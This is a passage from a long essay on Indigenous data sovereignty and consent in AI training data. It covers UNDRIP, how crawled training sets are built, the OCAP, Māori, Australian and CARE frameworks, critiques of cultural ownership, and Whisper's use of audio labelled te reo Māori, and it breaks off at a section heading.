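# Indigenous data sovereignty and consent in AI training data

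## Indigenous data and how AI training sets are made

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous Peoples to govern the collection, ownership and use of data from and about them. For most of its history, the idea concerned official statistics and research data. It now also applies to artificial intelligence, because developers build most large models from text, audio and images that automated programs copied from the web. This material includes stories, languages and records from Indigenous communities, which were not asked for permission.

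### Peoples, data and sovereignty

No United Nations body has adopted an official definition of "Indigenous". The UN factsheet *Who are indigenous peoples?* instead lists the characteristics that UN agencies use. People identify themselves as Indigenous and their community accepts them. Their society has roots older than colonisation or settlement, strong ties to its territory, and its own language, culture and institutions. It is not dominant in the country it lives in, and its members intend to remain a distinct people. The Lakota, the Maya, the Inuit, the Saami and the Māori all fit this description. A United Nations article (2026) puts the world's Indigenous population at more than 476 million, about 6.2 per cent of all people. Kukutai (2023) points out in *Indigenous data sovereignty* that the true figure is unknown because many governments do not count Indigenous people separately in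 their censuses.

The plural in "Peoples" matters because a Native nation in the United States has citizens, a government and laws. *Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez, 2019) bases the claim over data on that political standing, which a racial or ethnic group does not have.

Indigenous data means information in any form that is about Indigenous Peoples, their members, lands, languages or knowledge, or that they produced. Carroll and colleagues' examples include demographic profiles, maps of sacred lands, songs, social media activity, totem poles and calendar sticks. The definition is broad enough to cover a newspaper report from a reserve, a linguist's grammar of an Indigenous language and an Indigenous teenager's post. Indigenous data sovereignty need not require a committee to approve the use of every such item, which would be unworkable. In Maiam nayri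 Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty Communique* (2018), Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander delegates left each community to decide which data sets require active governance.

Governance here means the rules, bodies and procedures a people uses to exercise the right. For example, a nation has data governance if its research board can turn down a study. Without such a board, it still has the right in principle, but Carroll and colleagues consider sovereignty an aspiration until governance puts it into practice.

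In most policy discussions, "data sovereignty" belongs to states and means that data stored in a country fall under that country's laws. Governments often pursue it by making companies keep data on local servers. The Indigenous claim does not depend on where data are stored. A First Nation's health records in a government data centre in Ottawa satisfy the Canadian state's version of data sovereignty, but not the First Nation's if it has no say over them. Kukutai describes the Indigenous version as rejecting the assumption that the nation state is the legitimate place for power. A government could therefore build a "sovereign" national AI model on its own soil and machines and still take Indigenous data without permission.

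*Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron, 2024) traces the movement to Indigenous Peoples in English-speaking settler states in the 1990s, and notes that not everyone who does this work uses the name. A workshop in Canberra in July 2015, described in Kukutai and Taylor's *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples*, aimed to set an agenda for the movement. Two sets of principles, OCAP in Canada and the international CARE Principles, turn Indigenous data sovereignty into working rules.

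### The UN Declaration and the meaning of consent

Advocates base the claim on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (UNDRIP), which the United Nations General Assembly (2007) adopted on 13 September of that year. Because UNDRIP is a declaration, not a treaty, its force depends on whether and how each state has implemented it. Three of its articles are most relevant to training data, though none contains the word "data".

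Under Article 11, Indigenous peoples have the right to practise and revitalise their traditions. This includes protecting past, present and future manifestations of their cultures, such as artefacts, designs, ceremonies, performing arts and literature. States must provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property that others took without free, prior and informed consent or in violation of the people's own laws.

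Article 31 covers the heritage, knowledge and cultural expressions of Indigenous peoples, including their oral traditions, their literatures and what they know about plants and animals. It gives them the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" all of these. The right extends to intellectual property over these things, and states must take effective measures to protect this right.

Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions, in order to obtain their consent, before adopting a law or administrative measure that may affect them. A copyright exception for AI training would plausibly be such a measure, but a company's decision to download a web archive would not.

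A consent requirement for training data has to be inferred from this text. The consent phrase does not occur in Article 31, and in Article 11 it occurs only in the clause on redress for things already taken. The argument is that a right to control knowledge means little if others may use that knowledge without asking. I find no gap in that reasoning.

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples advises the Human Rights Council. Its 2018 study, *Free, prior and informed consent*, includes projects that use cultural heritage or knowledge for commercial purposes among those that require consent. The study also defines each word in its title.

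"Free" rules out intimidation, coercion and manipulation. It also means the people choose their own representatives under their own customs, help design the process, and feel no compulsion to join or stay in it. "Prior" means consent is sought while the proposal is being conceived and designed, before any other decision that lets it go ahead, and with enough time for the people to decide in their own way. "Informed" means they receive accurate, clear information in a language they understand, covering the project's size, purpose, reversibility, likely harms and any sharing of benefits.

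"Consent" is an explicit statement of agreement, usually in writing, from a legitimate authority of the people concerned. Silence is not consent, nor is agreement to something already decided. A general agreement that leaves out later phases of a project is not enough, and the parties must plan times to review and renew consent. A people may also refuse consent or withhold it for the time being. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples holds that no individual member can give or refuse consent, because it protects collective rights.

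### From web page to model

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Building a language model starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Few developers need to run their own crawl, because the non-profit Common Crawl Foundation gives its copies away. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on models small enough for a phone, draws on Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, three well-known training sets derived from Common Crawl. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes processing the same archive up to October 2025 for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

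The operator of a crawler decides what to collect, and the owner of a website can ask crawlers to stay away through a small file called robots.txt. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the Common Crawl foundation, state in *CommonLID* that Common Crawl has always respected that file. The choice to use it belongs to whoever runs the site, who may have no connection with the people the pages describe.

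Next, software identifies the language of each page, and the developers decide which languages to keep. *MobileLLM-R2* kept only pages that a classifier scored as English with a confidence of at least 0.65. Such software performs poorly on many of the world's languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues tested eight common tools on web text that speakers had labelled in 109 language varieties. Even on the languages each tool supports, average F1 scores ranged from 43.5 to 79.3 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed text and false matches. For many smaller languages, the tools' training data was almost entirely religious text, chiefly Bible translations, which differ greatly from text such as community notices.

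An English-language filter removes most writing in Indigenous languages but keeps Indigenous data recorded in English. For example, it keeps an anthropologist's English account of a ceremony and removes the community's account in its own language.

Developers then filter for quality. They write rules against spam and repetition, and many also train a model to grade pages. The grading criteria in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* include factual accuracy, coherence, information density, grammar, depth and safety, but not permission to use the text. These filtering choices can also affect later models. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, relied on the filters of earlier data sets and did not filter again.

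Deduplication then removes repeated text. It removed 11.6 per cent of the tokens in *MobileLLM-R2*, mostly overlap between the sets that came from Common Crawl. When copies differ slightly, the one that is kept may lack the original site's notice about restrictions. The same developers also removed 2.3 million documents because each shared a run of thirteen words with a test question. So developers can find and remove particular passages from a huge collection if they are given a list.

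Human judgement counts most in mixing. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They sorted web text into 24 topics and tested different proportions on small models. The best-performing mix was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. When they tested for a different skill, the procedure produced a different mix. They also repeated the best-rated pages up to seven times and discarded the worst. The choice of tests therefore indirectly determines how often a model is trained on any given page.

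In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model processes this mix and learns to predict each next token. Each prediction slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers have already chosen the documents by this stage. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and the two shorter stages that followed took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, so a developer would be reluctant to repeat them over a single story.

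Midtraining, one of those follow-ups, uses hand-picked sources again. Ettinger and colleagues considered 25 sources for mathematics alone. They rebuilt one promising set from scratch because its licence had restrictions, so they paid attention to permission where a known owner had attached written terms. Later tuning teaches the model to follow instructions and reason, using examples and rewards that people select. The developers decide what outsiders may see at release. The Olmo team published its data along with its weights, so a community can search the data for its own material. Many developers publish only the weights, or only provide access to a service.

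### Where the usual protections stop

Courts would seldom recognise an author for a story shaped by generations of tellers, and the rights that do exist often belong to the outsider who wrote it down. Copyright also covers wording and not knowledge, so anyone may restate a published plant remedy. In most countries it expires fifty to seventy years after the author's death, so the oldest ethnographies lose protection first, although their subjects often had little power to refuse. Carroll, Herczog and colleagues (2021) note in *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* that collectors often gathered cultural material under duress and with questionable consent. They add that outside institutions still control most Indigenous data, and that much of it is mislabelled within larger collections.

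Privacy law protects individuals, usually living ones whom the data identify. Removing names takes data mostly outside the law's protection, but leaves the Indigenous people they describe as recognisable as before. In the United States, projects funded by the National Institutes of Health must remove identities from genomic data and submit the data for wider sharing. A tribe that wants its members' data withheld has to invoke its own laws and ask for an exemption. *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data* (Hudson, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a collective right to privacy, under which a community could request that data be omitted or erased, and offers it as a basis for future law.

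A website's terms of use are weaker still, because they bind those who accept them, and crawlers usually collect pages without accepting them. Whether a crawler follows robots.txt depends largely on its operator's policy. Once a page is in the archive, later users tend to check the archive's terms rather than the site's. *CORTEX* (2026), a report on organising web text for training, cites Common Crawl's permission to use its data for any purpose, including commercial use, under the heading of data licence. Common Crawl can waive its own objections this way, but not those of the people who wrote the pages or the people the pages are about.

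In a hypothetical case from 1956, an elder tells a visiting linguist a story that her people tell only in winter. The linguist tapes it, publishes a transcript with an English translation, and leaves the papers to a university archive, which puts them online in 2009. A crawler copies the page. The language filter drops the transcript and keeps the translation, which the quality grader scores highly because it is tidy and informative. A homework site has also reposted the translation without the archive's note about winter, and deduplication happens to keep that copy. Some months later, a model trained on this data can retell the story to anyone at any time of year.

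The linguist's heirs may still hold copyright in the translation, but the elder's family probably holds no rights. Privacy law doesn't help them, because the elder has died and the story was never personal information about her. The archive could have blocked the crawler, but it didn't have to ask her people whether it should. In 1956 the elder agreed, as one person, to tell a story to one listener. Her people's institutions took no part, and nobody could have explained to her what a language model was. If her grandchildren write to the archive today, it can take the page down, but the copies in the crawl and the training sets will remain, as will the homework site's version.

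## The collective-rights frameworks and what they ask of a training set

Indigenous organisations wrote their rules for data with surveys, health records and archives in mind. The most relevant sets of principles are OCAP in Canada, the Māori principles in New Zealand, an Australian set and the international CARE Principles. None of them mentions AI training, so applying them to a training set takes some interpretation.

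### Four sets of principles

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014), it began in 1998 at a brainstorming session of the committee behind a national First Nations and Inuit health survey. The committee first called it "OCA", alluding to the Oka Crisis of 1990, an armed standoff over Mohawk land in Quebec, and soon added the P for possession.

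Ownership means that a community collectively owns its information, as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage from collection to destruction. Access gives First Nations the right to see data about themselves wherever the data are, and to decide who else may see them. Possession is physical control of the data. The First Nations Information Governance Centre treats the four as inseparable, so an institution can't adopt access without possession. The Centre's shorter statement, *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* (2022), adds that the principles belong specifically to First Nations and that each nation may express them in its own way.

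The Māori network Te Mana Raraunga names each of its six principles after a Māori concept. Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018) sets them out as follows:

- **Rangatiratanga (authority).** Māori have the right to control Māori data from creation to reuse, and to have data that support self-government. The data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible.
- **Whakapapa (relationships, literally genealogy).** Records should show where data came from, why and in what setting someone collected them, and who took part. Categories should serve Māori needs, and governance should protect later generations from harm.
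- **Whanaungatanga (obligations).** Those who handle data answer to the people the data came from. They must balance individuals' rights against the group's, and in some contexts the group's rights prevail.
- **Kotahitanga (collective benefit).** Māori should benefit individually and together, which requires a trained Māori data workforce.
- **Manaakitanga (reciprocity).** Free, prior and informed consent underpins all collection and use. Where the consent is less well defined, stronger governance must make up for it. Analysts should avoid work that stigmatises or blames Māori.
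- **Kaitiakitanga (guardianship).** Māori protocols and knowledge guide the use of data, and Māori decide which data are *tapu* (under controlled access) and which are *noa* (open).

A research group has since carried these ideas over from data to software, in Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023).

The Australian principles come from a June 2018 summit in Canberra, where Maiam nayri Wingara and the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute gathered more than 40 Indigenous delegates. The delegates asserted five rights. They claimed control of the whole "data ecosystem", including its infrastructure, and data structures that are accountable to Indigenous peoples. They also claimed data that keep their context and can be broken down to individual communities, data that are relevant to self-government, and data that protect individual and collective interests.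 Communities may also stay out of any data process that breaks these principles, but they can exercise this right only if they know about the process, and web crawler operators do not tell them.

### CARE as a complement to FAIR

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) grew out of a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) reports that the organisers compared nine existing frameworks, six of them Indigenous. The mainstream frameworks dealt mainly with the data themselves, while the Indigenous ones emphasised the people behind the data and the purpose of using them. Participants thought the mainstream frameworks covered the technical side adequately, so they wrote principles for people and purpose.

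FAIR, the best known of the mainstream frameworks, is a 2016 standard under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can be FAIR without being open, since a closed data set can have a good catalogue entry, a standard format and clear rules for access. But a data steward can meet all four requirements without asking whether anyone should use the data at all. If the university archive had made the elder's winter story FAIR, the translation would have a permanent identifier, a searchable description and a clear licence, but nobody would have needed to speak to her people. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) criticises FAIR for ignoring differences in power and the history of how people gathered the data.

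The drafters had good reason to add to FAIR rather than replace it. Indigenous governments need data too, for example to plan clinics or defend a land claim, and they cannot govern records they cannot find. In their 2021 paper on joining the two standards, Carroll and colleagues recommend making Indigenous data FAIR as a first step. Where a data set mixes Indigenous and other material, as a web-scale training set does, they want machine-readable provenance and a marked "decision point" at which a user must seek consent.

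A researcher can usually assess alone whether a data set is FAIR, but checking it against CARE requires engaging with people. Carroll and colleagues hope that software will eventually find and contact the decision-maker automatically. Software could plausibly send a request to the right office, but someone there would still have to answer it.

Indigenous data advocates and the open-data movement also disagreed over "open by default", a principle of the Open Data Charter. Supporters of open data argued over the phrase among themselves in 2018, some calling it a key tenet and others finding it hard to define or apply. Under CARE, the community decides how open its data should be. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (July 2025) recommends "leading with CARE" when making data more FAIR. In practice, a steward should decide whether to share data before working out how.

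### Possession, ownership and local rules

The frameworks share most of their aims but differ on possession, among other points that matter for AI. OCAP includes possession because First Nations generally have little control over data that others, especially governments, hold. Te Mana Raraunga only prefers that data be stored in New Zealand, although some Māori want to go further. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori community's meeting ground, are considering how to recover data about their land and water and host it on that land.

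Hudson and colleagues define the right to possess more loosely, as legal control over how data move. A nation could obtain that control through an agreement with an outside institution, wherever the servers are. CARE has no possession rule.

A large advantage of physical possession is that it can keep material out of training data without the developer's cooperation. A crawler cannot copy a recording that exists only on a community's disconnected server. An agreement binds only the institution that signed it, not a company that copied the recording from a public page. But possession protects only material that is not already on the web.

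The frameworks also differ on whether a people owns its data. OCAP and the Australian communiqué both refer to ownership, and Te Mana Raraunga includes ownership in its definition of Māori data sovereignty alongside its principle of guardianship. Amber Craig, the Māori technologist in Hill's report, describes information as a living *taonga*, or treasure, that people steward but do not own. The CARE text refers to authority to control and does not use the word "ownership".

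This affects what a community can agree to. An owner can normally sell a thing and have no further say in it, while a guardian has duties to the thing, to ancestors and to descendants, and may have no power to sell. A single payment for permanent, unrestricted training rights could therefore satisfy an ownership rule but violate a guardianship rule. But OCAP's version of ownership is less commercial than it sounds, because it rests on a comparison with personal information, which people in most legal systems have rights over but cannot sell outright.

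The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2025 communiqué calls CARE a minimum standard and tells users to follow a people's own principles where they exist. A people without its own principles can use CARE as a starting point. CARE also applies to data that has already been collected, so a developer cannot exempt a crawl because it is old.

In principle, local rules should take priority, because a global standard that overrode a people's own law would defeat its purpose. But following local rules is very demanding at web scale. Carroll, Garba and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate of more than 5,000 distinct Indigenous cultures in over 90 countries. A developer could write one CARE policy for its whole training set, but under CARE, a people's own policy would override it wherever one existed.

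### A scraped training set against CARE

CARE has twelve sub-principles. The table summarizes each one and lists the most a developer could do to follow it after copying the web without permission.

| Sub-principle | What it requires | After scraping |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Inclusive development and innovation | Institutions actively support Indigenous nations' own use and reuse of data | Possible |
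| C2. Improved governance and citizen engagement | Data help communities plan services and judge outside policies | Possible, with useful access |
| C3. Equitable outcomes | Communities benefit fairly from any value made | Possible where the source is known |
| A1. Recognising rights and interests | Collective and individual free, prior and informed consent to collection and use | Impossible for collection |
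| A2. Data for governance | Indigenous data are available to the communities | Possible if the data are searchable |
| A3. Governance of data | Communities set protocols and lead on stewardship and access | Possible only for later use |
| R1. Positive relationships | Use rests on respect, reciprocity and trust, as the people define them | Possible only for later use |
| R2. Expanding capability and capacity | Users help build data skills, a workforce and infrastructure | Possible |
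| R3. Indigenous languages and worldviews | Resources go to creating data grounded in these | Possible, through separate work |
| E1. Minimising harm and maximising benefit | Data do not stigmatise, and the people concerned assess harms and benefits | Partly possible |
| E2. Justice | Relevant communities have representation in the process | Possible only for later decisions |
| E3. Future use | Metadata record provenance, purpose, consent and limits on reuse | Possible only where records survive |

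Collective benefit is the easiest part to satisfy after the fact. A developer could fund a nation's own language tools, or open its training data to the nation's health office, as the Olmo team has opened its data to everyone. C3 ties the benefit to Indigenous communities' own aspirations for wellbeing. The argument that a capable chatbot benefits everyone, including Indigenous users, falls short of this because a product offered to everyone on the same terms returns nothing in particular to the people whose knowledge went into it.

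Scraping cannot satisfy authority to control, even in principle, because consent must come before collection and a scraper collects first. Better language identification or a larger legal team would not change that order. A developer could copy a page briefly, identify the people concerned, and delete the copy unless they agree to its use. This would be a great improvement, but the first copy would still be collected without consent. Te Mana Raraunga's rule that stronger governance should make up for less defined consent might help with a vague agreement from decades ago, but it is hard to apply when there was no agreement at all.

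The obstacle is copying without permission, not automation itself. A crawler could meet A1 if a community invited it onto the community's own site and set the terms. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Roberts and Montoya, 2023) goes further and presents data mining itself as a colonial practice in opposition to CARE. CARE does not support so broad a conclusion, because its first sub-principle requires institutions to support the use and reuse of data by Indigenous nations, which may well want to mine their own archives.

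Under the responsibility principle, R1 describes use as "unviable" unless it rests on relationships that the people concerned define. A developer that does not know whose pages it has copied cannot have such a relationship. Starting one afterwards would be worthwhile, but the people would be negotiating over something already taken. R2 and R3 cost money and staff time but raise no difficulty of principle, since a company could pay for community recordings and training programmes regardless of how it had used web data.

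Ethics covers the content of the data as well as permission. Maiam nayri Wingara, the Australian Indigenous Governance Institute and the Lowitja Institute (2023) complained of data that blame Indigenous people and strip out context. A web crawl collects plenty of such writing, and a page that describes a community only through its crime figures can still pass a quality grader's tests for accuracy and grammar. Developers could filter out such pages, but E1 requires the people concerned to judge the harm, so a classifier trained on the developer's own idea of stigma wouldn't be enough. Developers also can't reliably recover the metadata E3 requires once the archive's note is gone and only a homework site's copy remains.

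A developer might instead remove everything it recognises as Indigenous data. This would stop further use without consent, but the developer would be making the decision without any Indigenous body. Carroll and colleagues warn that leaving such data out because they seem like extra work erases Indigenous Peoples from what others build with data and biases the results. To comply with CARE, the developer must ask the relevant Indigenous body whether it may use the data, and accept the answer whether it is yes or no.

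### The case for a collective right

These frameworks assume that a people can hold a right over information that none of its members holds alone. Someone who doubts this will see little force in the CARE test, so the argument needs setting out in full:

1. A people holds much of its knowledge jointly, under its own rules about who may learn it and pass it on.
2. The misuse of information about a people can harm the whole group, including members who never shared anything.
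3. One person can give away only what is theirs, and can accept risks only for themselves.
4. So no single member can license such information on behalf of the rest.
5. If anyone is to give permission, the people's own institutions have the best claim to do so.

The first two premises support the conclusion separately and cover different data. A collective claim over the winter story depends mainly on joint holding. A survey of drinking habits is not ancestral knowledge, so a collective claim over it depends on harm. An Indigenous teenager's post about football fits neither premise well. In its communiqué on universities, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (2023) calls any data concerning Indigenous Peoples Indigenous data, but this argument gives a people a strong claim to control only some of that data.

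#### Joint knowledge, single authors and blurred edges

Mainstream institutions are familiar with the idea of joint holding. Carroll, Garba and colleagues quote a 2019 Smithsonian directive which recognises that some material may be the private domain of particular individuals, clans or societies, or may require a certain level of knowledge to view. Someone who learns a song under those conditions receives it with limits attached, much as an employee receives a trade secret.

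But Indigenous people also write novels and make films of their own. In the best-known critique of cultural ownership, *Can Culture Be Copyrighted?*, the anthropologist Michael Brown (1998) asks what would become of artists such as the novelist Louise Erdrich, who have drawn on Native identities to make art that crosses ethnic lines. A rule that gave a nation control over everything its members create would be bad.

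The argument above does not justify such a rule. An author who invents a plot can license it on her own, because the first premise does not apply. If her novel retells a restricted clan story, her permission is necessary but not enough for that part. CARE recognises both individual and collective consent without ranking them, which fits this reading. Te Mana Raraunga goes further in stating that collective rights will sometimes prevail, and that statement needs a limit that the brief does not supply.

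Brown also argues that cultures have no clear borders. People belong to societies, he writes, and a culture is a flexible set of understandings that changes and borrows. He repeats an example from the anthropologist Philippe Descola: the Greeks gave the world the syllogism, but nobody thinks they own it or that software companies owe them money. To enforce cultural ownership, officials would have to decide who counts as Native and what counts as Native knowledge, and Brown doubts that this would help minorities.

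The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah made a related argument in his 2006 book *Cosmopolitanism*, using the ancient Nok sculptures from what is now Nigeria. Their makers can't have made them for Nigeria, which did not yet exist. Appiah accepts that the Nigerian government may look after them, but as a trustee for humanity.

Much of this criticism does not apply to the data frameworks, because the right they describe belongs to a people as a political body, not to a culture. A First Nation can borrow freely from its neighbours and remain a nation. Appiah's example depends on a long break between the sculptors and the present state, but the winter story belongs to a people that still exists and still has a rule about when to tell it.

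The objection is much stronger against the scope of the right. Neighbouring peoples often tell versions of the same story, and one people may welcome its use in AI while another refuses. The frameworks have no rule for that case. The Australian approach reduces the problem by letting each community choose what to govern, because a claim to chosen material is far smaller than a claim to everything the community's culture has influenced.

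#### Harm to people who never took part

Good evidence supports the second premise. The First Nations Information Governance Centre's 2014 paper describes a 1970s study of alcoholism in Barrow, Alaska, whose researchers announced their unfavourable findings at a press conference in Philadelphia. People in Barrow and nearby communities faced stigma. The town's bond rating also fell, which hurt the whole community financially, including any resident who had refused to take part in the study.

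Removing names doesn't prevent this sort of harm. From 2001, Health Canada gave the company Brogan detailed pharmacy claims from First Nations patients, and Brogan offered the data for sale to drug companies. The department had removed personal identifiers but left in the ones for communities, so a buyer could still learn a good deal about a named community. It did not tell First Nations until 2007, and it reasoned that no privacy interest remained once the names were gone.

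The same paper describes how a University of British Columbia researcher took 883 vials of blood from Nuu-chah-nulth people in the 1980s for an arthritis study. He later used the blood for other research, including work to support his theories of migration across the Bering Strait, which disregarded the people's own account of their creation. This unannounced change of purpose is the closest parallel to AI training, in which a page put online for schoolchildren becomes material for a commercial product.

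These cases alone do not establish a veto. Accurate journalism can also harm a town by lowering its bond rating, but few people think the town should be able to block it. Requiring a group's permission depends on a further claim, which Indigenous advocates do make, that a people has a right to govern itself, including its dealings with outsiders. Someone who rejects that claim should still accept that anyone using data that could harm a group ought to at least consult the group first.

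#### Control over members

If no member can license shared knowledge alone, somebody in the community has power over the others. Brown considers this a serious danger. He cites research by Elizabeth Brandt on Taos Pueblo in New Mexico, where religious secrecy protects ceremonies from outsiders but also withholds knowledge from Pueblo people who aren't authorized to have it. Brandt says this secrecy upholds the religious hierarchy. Brown adds that institutional secrecy nearly always leads to abuses of power, and that liberal democracies therefore limit it.

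The anthropologist David Cleveland replied in the same journal issue that Brown's "realism" seems like common sense only to people who already hold liberal democratic values. That is partly fair, but it offers little help to a Pueblo woman who disagrees with her leaders, and some members of every people hold liberal values themselves.

A better answer is to keep the right narrow, so that a nation can refuse a developer but has no authority over what its members say, write or publish. This still carries some danger. Suppose a woman publishes an account of abuse by her council, and the council refuses AI training on all material about the nation. Models would then repeat official statements from elsewhere without her criticism. She should be the one who decides whether to license her testimony about her own life and her criticism of those in power. Hudson and colleagues say that a people defining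 how data represent it should take account of the different voices within it. They don't say how, and it is just as difficult to decide which body may speak for a people.

#### Material that is already public

Brown gives the careful version of many people's first reaction, which is that anyone may learn from a published page. He describes copyright as a bargain that gives an author a limited monopoly, after which the work passes to everyone. He was responding to much wider claims, such as a 1995 declaration in which a group of Apache tribes demanded exclusive control over all images, stories, beliefs and ideas relating to the Apache, including those by outsiders. Brown argues that a permanent right of that kind would prevent historians from writing specifically about Apache religion. He also argues that large corporations would gain most, because they would soon claim ownership of ideas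 too.

Brown is right about ownership of ideas, but CARE doesn't require such ownership. A rule about training data can be much narrower. If a developer leaves the winter story out of its training set, the archive's page stays up and anyone can still read it, quote it or write a book about it. Brown worries about citizens losing access to the public domain, but here they keep that access, and the only loss is that one company can't build the text into a product. His concern would apply to a rule that covered every sentence about a people, because a model that had learned no history of the Apache would serve the public badly, including Apache readers.

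Calling material "public" also leaves out who made it public. Brown opens with an anthropologist's drawings of Navajo dry paintings, which healers traditionally destroy when the ritual ends. The drawings had long since appeared in a book, but the healers had not chosen to publish them. Brown would judge each old record by the ethical standards of its time, and would restrict it only where a serious violation did lasting damage. That test is reasonable for access to archives but too lenient for AI training. Training is a new use, so developers can follow today's standards of consent, whatever standards a collector followed in 1956.

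Other replies to Brown concern the law and the balance of power. The legal scholar Rosemary Coombe pointed out that many Indigenous claims involve patents and trademarks, not copyright, and that none of these rights is absolute. Cleveland noted that advocates for local farmers at first wanted free access to all crop varieties and turned to exclusive rights only after industrial countries strongly opposed this. That history weakens the charge, repeated in Brown's *Who Owns Native Culture?* (2003), that advocates for Native peoples imitate the "privatizing logic" of corporations. Some advocates took up property claims because others were already using property law against them.

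Brown's final, practical objection is that digital copies spread so easily that attempts to control information will fail. He has largely been right about the web as a whole. Training is easier to control, because a developer assembles the training data in one place and could screen them against a community's list, as it does against test questions.

Brown recommends joint stewardship instead of ownership, with museums and Native communities compromising over particular collections. CARE's emphasis on relationships is similar, and it would be a reasonable approach for a developer to adopt. But Brown concedes that joint stewardship is harder to achieve with corporations that take knowledge for profit. For them he relies on public pressure and licensing partnerships, which both depend on a community finding out that a company has its data.

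## How Indigenous languages and knowledge reach training sets without permission

Communities seldom learn that a developer has used their data. The best-documented cases come from speech technology, where researchers usually publish how many hours of audio they used in each language, and from universities, where people present their work in public. Speech recordings are also sensitive. The University of Auckland's *Hey, Siri* (2022) explains that Māori regard them as *taonga* and share them on trust with researchers, who become guardians of the recordings rather than owners.

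### OpenAI's Whisper and te reo Māori

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech in many languages and translates it into English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes training it on 680,000 hours of internet audio that came with transcripts, but does not name the websites. A chart at the back of the paper lists 1,381 of those hours for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and 338 for Hawaiian.

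The entry for Māori caught the attention of Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station in Kaitāia, New Zealand, which builds its own speech models and runs a language technology project called Papa Reo. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) remark in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* that Whisper got little attention while complaints about image generators and artists' copyright filled the news. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) picked out their main questions in a blog entry, *8th February 2023*. Mahelona and colleagues asked where developers of such models get Indigenous data, who gives them access, and who gave them the right to make something new from the data and release it openly.

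OpenAI released Whisper openly, so anyone can download it and build a Māori-language product on it. Even OpenAI can no longer decide who uses what the model learned.

The Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, a teaching text on the episode, quotes the response that, as a matter of self-determination, foreign governments and corporations should not make the key decisions that affect these communities. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, found similar worries among Indigenous technology and culture experts, although they accepted that such tools could help revive their languages.

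#### What the 1,381 hours contain

The paper shows only that a program labelled 1,381 hours of recordings as Māori and that these came with English text, though Te Hiku Media and Chandran both took the figure to mean 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. OpenAI used one program to guess the language of each recording and another to identify the language of its transcript. It kept pairs whose languages matched as transcription examples. It discarded the rest, except those with English transcripts, which it used as examples of translation into English. All 1,381 hours are in the translation list, and Māori does not appear in the transcription list.

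This rule turns some labelling mistakes into false translations. When the program misidentified an English recording as Welsh, its English captions entered the training data as a translation from Welsh. Radford and colleagues noticed that Whisper translated Welsh badly, even though Welsh had the fourth-largest amount of translation data, ahead of French and Spanish. They inspected the Welsh data and found that most of it was English. They don't report a similar check on the Māori data.

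The Māori figure also looks too high. The chart lists more translation data for Māori than for Swedish or Indonesian, and it lists 1,614 hours for Latin, which few people speak. Whisper's results on FLEURS, a speech test in 102 languages, also suggest that the Māori figure is too high.

| Language | Translation hours | Transcription hours | Translation score (BLEU) | Word error rate in transcription |
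|---|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 1,381 | None listed | 10.2 | 38.5% |
| Welsh | 8,263 | 73 | 13.0 | 33.0% |
| Indonesian | 1,174 | 1,014 | 29.1 | 7.1% |
| Occitan | 49 | None listed | 20.2 | 75.3% |
| Yoruba | 432 | None listed | 1.4 | 94.8% |
| Shona | 279 | None listed | 1.8 | 121.0% |

The scores are for the second version of the largest model. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, and higher is better. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so it can exceed 100 per cent.

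Whisper translates Māori even worse than Welsh, which fits the suspicion that much of the "Māori" audio is English. But it transcribes Māori far better than expected for a model that had not been trained on any Māori speech. Every other Latin-alphabet language for which it had no transcription data has an error rate of at least 75 per cent. Māori's regular spelling may have helped, but Whisper probably also learned from real Māori speech, perhaps in recordings with mixed captions that the software classified as something else. The true amount of Māori speech could be well below 1,381 hours, though that count would leave out any that the software misidentified as another language.

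The complaint about consent would be the same for a hundred hours of recordings as for a thousand. If anything, the labelling errors strengthen it, because a developer that can't reliably tell Māori from English can't work out whom to ask for permission. Some of the mislabelled English recordings may also come from Māori broadcasters, whose English programmes are Indigenous data too.

#### The request to take Māori out

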